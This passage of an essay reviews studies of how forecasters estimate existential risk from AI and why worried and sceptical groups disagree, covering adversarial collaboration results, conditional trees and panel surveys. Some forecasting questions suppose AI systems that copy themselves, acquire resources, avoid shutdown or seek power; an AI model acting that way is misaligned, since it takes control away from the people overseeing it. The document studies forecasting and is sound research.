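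Honest forecasters also have to find every step plausible to be worried about AI risk, but need only one good objection to be sceptical. So uniformly high estimates are no better evidence of bias than a mixture of high and low ones.

If a forecaster thinks the total risk is low, a coherence shift should pull the estimate for every step down toward that conclusion, whereas wishful thinking could lower just one, since one low estimate is enough to make the total low. Thorstad, whose total was by far the lowest among Carlsmith's reviewers, put alignment difficulty at 0.1 percent but timelines at 75 percent and catastrophe at 98 percent. Those estimates fit a specific objection or a specific motive better than a coherence shift.

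In other respects, motivated reasoning should look the same in worried and unworried people. Both groups should examine unwelcome arguments more harshly than welcome ones, resist changing their overall estimates when they have to give up an argument, and feel that they are just following the evidence.

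## What happens when forecasters debate and revise

Comparing a forecaster's estimates with the same person's earlier ones should remove the effect of temperament, which can distort comparisons between different people. A cheerful person is usually still cheerful two months later, so temperament should affect both sets of estimates about equally and cancel out when we subtract one from the other.

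The subtraction has to use log-odds. Suppose some news should raise a risk estimate from 10 to 20 percent, and a gloomy forecaster adds 1 to every estimate in log-odds. That forecaster's estimate rises from 23 to 40 percent, which is 17 points instead of 10. But in log-odds both estimates rise by 0.8, so the gloom doesn't affect the change.

If news moves estimates for linked steps together but leaves unlinked ones unchanged, a fixed temperament can't be the reason. But comparing someone's earlier and later answers doesn't remove the effect of a passing mood, since a person who is calm in April and frightened in May could change all their answers. Temperament may also matter if anxious people react more strongly to bad news. People also answer slightly differently each time for no particular reason, which affects changes more than single estimates because a change includes the noise in both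 answers.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration held in April and May 2023. In this kind of project, people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the risk above 10 percent.

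Participants estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side and they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

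The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the groups still disagreed so much.

| Hypothesis | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The two sides had not engaged enough or did not understand each other | Moderate evidence against |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | Explains little of the gap |
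| They expected different things in the longer term | Substantial evidence for |
| They had different worldviews that go beyond AI | Often connected to the disagreement |

The researchers rejected poor understanding as an explanation for the disagreement, mainly because each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out one participant's argument that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics themselves argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong. If six things must all happen and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance of catastrophe is 26 percent under the sceptics' argument, while the chance of survival is 26 percent under the concerned participant's. Two people who give each step the same probability can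 therefore reach opposite conclusions because they divided the problem differently.

### Looking for cruxes

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would most change their forecasts. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they answered in about an hour. Nearly all concerned events before 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk would be if it happened. The risk if it did not happen followed from the rule

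P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe | event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe | no event).

For example, someone might put the overall risk at 20 percent, the chance of the event at 35 percent, and the risk if it happens at 28 percent. Their estimate of the risk without the event must then be 15.7 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues call the expected reduction in a person's uncertainty the value of information. In this example, learning whether the event happens would remove, on average, about 2 percent of the uncertainty that an infallible oracle would remove. The concerned group's best questions for 2030 had about the same value.

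The crux that would bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer is expected to close about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point, mostly because the concerned participant would become slightly less worried if METR found no such abilities.

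A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by probability. Someone at 0.1 percent therefore cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever rising above 1 percent, so small expected changes are not a sign of stubbornness.

The two groups' best questions hardly overlapped. The concerned participants wanted to know about alignment research and war between major powers, while the sceptics wanted to know whether technologies able to kill everyone were coming and whether AI would seek power or swing an election. But each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning other superforecasters for the sceptics and five well-known alignment researchers for the concerned participants. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would ignore the alignment researchers. Group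 loyalty could explain this, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people see a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information.

### Assuming that alignment is solved

The value of a crux depends partly on how likely the event is. If we ignore that likelihood and assume the event happens, the answers become a version of the earlier test in which everyone makes the same assumption about a possible shared driver. The log-odds here are calculated from the published medians.

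| Assumption | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, at the start of the project | 25% | 0.10% | 5.8 |
| By 2030, there is a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have studied it closely accept | 2% | 0.10% | 3.0 |
| METR finds the dangerous abilities by 2030 | 25% | 1% | 3.5 |
| World output grows by over 15 percent in some year before 2070 | 26% | 0.5% | 4.2 |
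| Major powers go to war by 2030 | 40% | 0.20% | 5.8 |

If alignment were solved, the concerned group's estimate would fall to 2 percent, less than a tenth of its starting value. We would expect this drop if the difficulty of alignment were a large part of their reason for concern, whereas people who simply expected the worst would find something else to worry about. The group's estimate would still be twenty times that of the sceptics.

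However, the alignment question was one of the ten-minute questions, and experts chosen by the concerned side would decide whether the solution counted. Someone whose pessimism came from mood would still know that alignment is supposed to be the reason for it, and could answer accordingly. The procedure also affects the numbers, since the gap was 4.6 instead of 3.5 when participants answered a ten-minute version of the METR question.

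Members of the same group also disagreed about what an event would mean. Six of the concerned participants thought explosive economic growth would make catastrophe less likely, because it would suggest that people can control powerful AI, while five thought it would make catastrophe more likely. If the concerned participants shared only a bad feeling about AI, they would have little reason to split this way.

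The probabilities they gave the events are harder to explain by their beliefs about alignment. The concerned group's median was higher on 30 of the 37 estimates (counting the ten-minute and hour-long versions separately), the sceptics' was higher on four, and three were tied. The concerned participants thought a war between major powers more likely (11.5 against 2 percent), which general gloom could explain. But they also thought it far more likely that the US government would require safety testing before companies release AI systems (80 against 10 percent). They apparently expected more change of almost every kind, good and bad.

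That could reflect a considered belief that the world is about to change quickly. It could also reflect a difference in how forecasters choose probabilities, since superforecasters often start by assuming that things will stay as they are, and most of the questions were about whether something new would happen. Either would raise a person's estimates for several steps at once, even if that person weren't pessimistic.

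### The next thousand years

Participants also estimated the chance that AI will do severe harm over the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, the world's population falling by half, and average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

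These are medians, so the figures for the periods do not add up exactly. At the end of the project, the two sides' estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by 5.3 in log-odds. Counting every kind of severe harm reduces the gap to 1.9, and extending the period to a thousand years reduces it to 0.4.

The sceptics thought severe harm between 2100 and 2200 was four times as likely as the concerned participants did, although generally optimistic people should expect that century to go well too. This is partly because the concerned participants expected much of the harm to come earlier, but the sceptics' estimate is still higher for futures that reach 2100 without severe harm. In those futures, the medians imply a risk over the following century of about 13 percent for the sceptics and 5 percent for the concerned.

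The two groups' answers better fit a disagreement about speed and adaptation. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics argued that some important tasks will resist automation and that robots will lag behind software. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people will develop such AI and not deploy it widely, compared with 4 percent for the concerned group. One sceptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

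Still, forecasts for the year 3023 may contain very little information. People who have no idea what will happen might all choose around 30 or 40 percent, and their agreement would show only that they were equally uncertain.

### Worldview or special pleading?

Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Someone who distrusts all such arguments will give low estimates on many subjects, so this difference could make estimates correlate even if views about alignment played no part.

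Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this was a worldview. One said it counts as a worldview only if the concerned participants also trust long arguments on other subjects; if they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever they normally prefer, because the historical record favours the other side.

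One commenter in the same discussion raised the possibility of motivated reasoning, writing that AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster has little to lose by moving from 0.1 to 2 or 3 percent. That is a fair point about incentives, but it does not explain why the concerned participants' estimates were the ones that mostly fell.

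The organisers also suspected that the two groups differed in personality. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which suggests they were more conscientious, and early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. Nobody measured either trait. In the Japanese and Chinese surveys, people high in openness had more positive attitudes to AI, so even if the concerned group was more open, that would not mean it was gloomier.

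### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked what people would think if several cruxes came true together, which the adversarial collaboration never did. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 and named an event, perhaps in 2030, that would change the estimate. The interviewee then assumed the event had happened, gave a new estimate, and moved on to a later event, so the possible paths form a branching tree.

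The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions and selected the most promising for a longer survey. Eight sceptical superforecasters who had taken part in the adversarial collaboration answered every survey question, and 11 concerned experts each answered a random few. If someone's answers were mathematically impossible, the survey asked them to revise. The table shows how much an event would multiply the average person's estimate of extinction risk.

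| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 1.9 | 13.4 |
| By 2030, specialists think pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| By 2070, investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 4.2 | 1.3 |
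| By 2070, no aligned AGI exists | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Each question had only four to six experts, so one person's opinion can change a result a lot. The 13.4 comes mostly from one superforecaster, who would go from 0.1 to 10 percent. The absence of aligned AGI, in the last row, sounds like bad news, and it would make the experts more worried but the superforecasters slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that nobody had built AGI of any kind. If so, they were reasoning about what the event would imply rather than reacting to how alarming it sounded.

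Seven superforecasters then considered four of the events together. They gave the 16 possible combinations probabilities that had to add up to 100 percent, and estimated the risk of extinction in each. If all four events happened, the average risk would be 10.7 times as high as before, and if none did, it would be 0.3 times as high. Multiplying these forecasters' separate multipliers for the four events gives over 1,000, which would push the risk past 100 percent. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the separate multipliers average each person's ratio and give extreme answers more influence. But some overlap is likely, since an AI system that kills a million people has probably sought power too. Learning that both happened therefore gives a forecaster less new information than the two separate multipliers suggest.

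The exercise shows that people can state how events depend on one another when asked. It does not show that their original estimates came from these dependencies, or that they would revise their estimates to match them if one of the events happened. The experts, who were the more worried side, did not estimate the 16 combinations, so their views on how the events combine are unknown.

### What people changed when they changed their minds

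Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk about fourfold, one from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent. The other five did not change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues cannot tell whether events or the exercise itself changed the two forecasters' minds.

In the adversarial collaboration, six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of policymakers and the public. One dropped from 60 to 30 percent, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Another had left regulation out of their original model and went from 21 to 18 percent after considering it. They were responding to a spring in which GPT-4, a much more capable model, had just appeared and governments had begun to react. These three lowered their totals because they had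 changed their minds about how society would respond, which fits reasoning about a particular part of the argument. Someone guided by mood might well have found the same events frightening. But the three gave only new totals with short explanations, and people can be wrong about their own reasons.

At the Harvard event, by contrast, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared the answers the same 89 people gave before and after a talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote the study, and a discussion that included counterarguments. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

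| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their estimates most. This fits the idea that the talk worked by giving people new arguments, since experts had presumably heard those arguments already. But familiar arguments may also be less frightening, so mood could produce the same pattern. People also became more confident, and those whose estimates rose most tended to gain the most confidence (a correlation of 0.29). The study treats this as a sign of learning, but coherence shifts also make people surer of their conclusions. The second survey took place at the end of the event, when any alarm would still have been fresh and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. A third survey a month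 later would have helped. The survey had only one question about probability, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their estimates of particular steps.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better suited to tracking revisions because it repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this may help separate genuine updating from noise. Both could be present, since Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation came from uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts and the other half from disagreement between experts.

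*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the panel's first repeated question, which forecasters answered again in spring 2026 after nine months. They estimated how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one point of their earlier answer. On average, they had come to expect a more powerful technology, but the scale does not distinguish good effects from bad ones. In the same survey, most experts and superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

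In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the risk is higher with rapid progress because it leaves less time to adapt. The experts stated this link, which Kokotajlo also described to Heninger, as part of their forecasts.

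None of these studies can show whether estimates of linked steps move together while those of unlinked steps do not, because none reports the same people's estimates of several steps before and after the same news. The data from the superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions come close, but more forecasters joined partway through, so any difference between the first answers and the final medians could partly reflect the new members' views. The expert panel's survey on risk closed on June 10, 2026, so it contains no reactions to later incidents.

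Even with the right data, the changes might be hard to detect. Suppose progress can only be slow or rapid, and an expert accepts that the risk is 2 percent if it is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. If the expert raises the chance of rapid progress from 20 to 30 percent, their overall risk estimate should rise only from 3.6 to 4.4 percent. Many people would give answers that far apart if asked the same question twice in one week.
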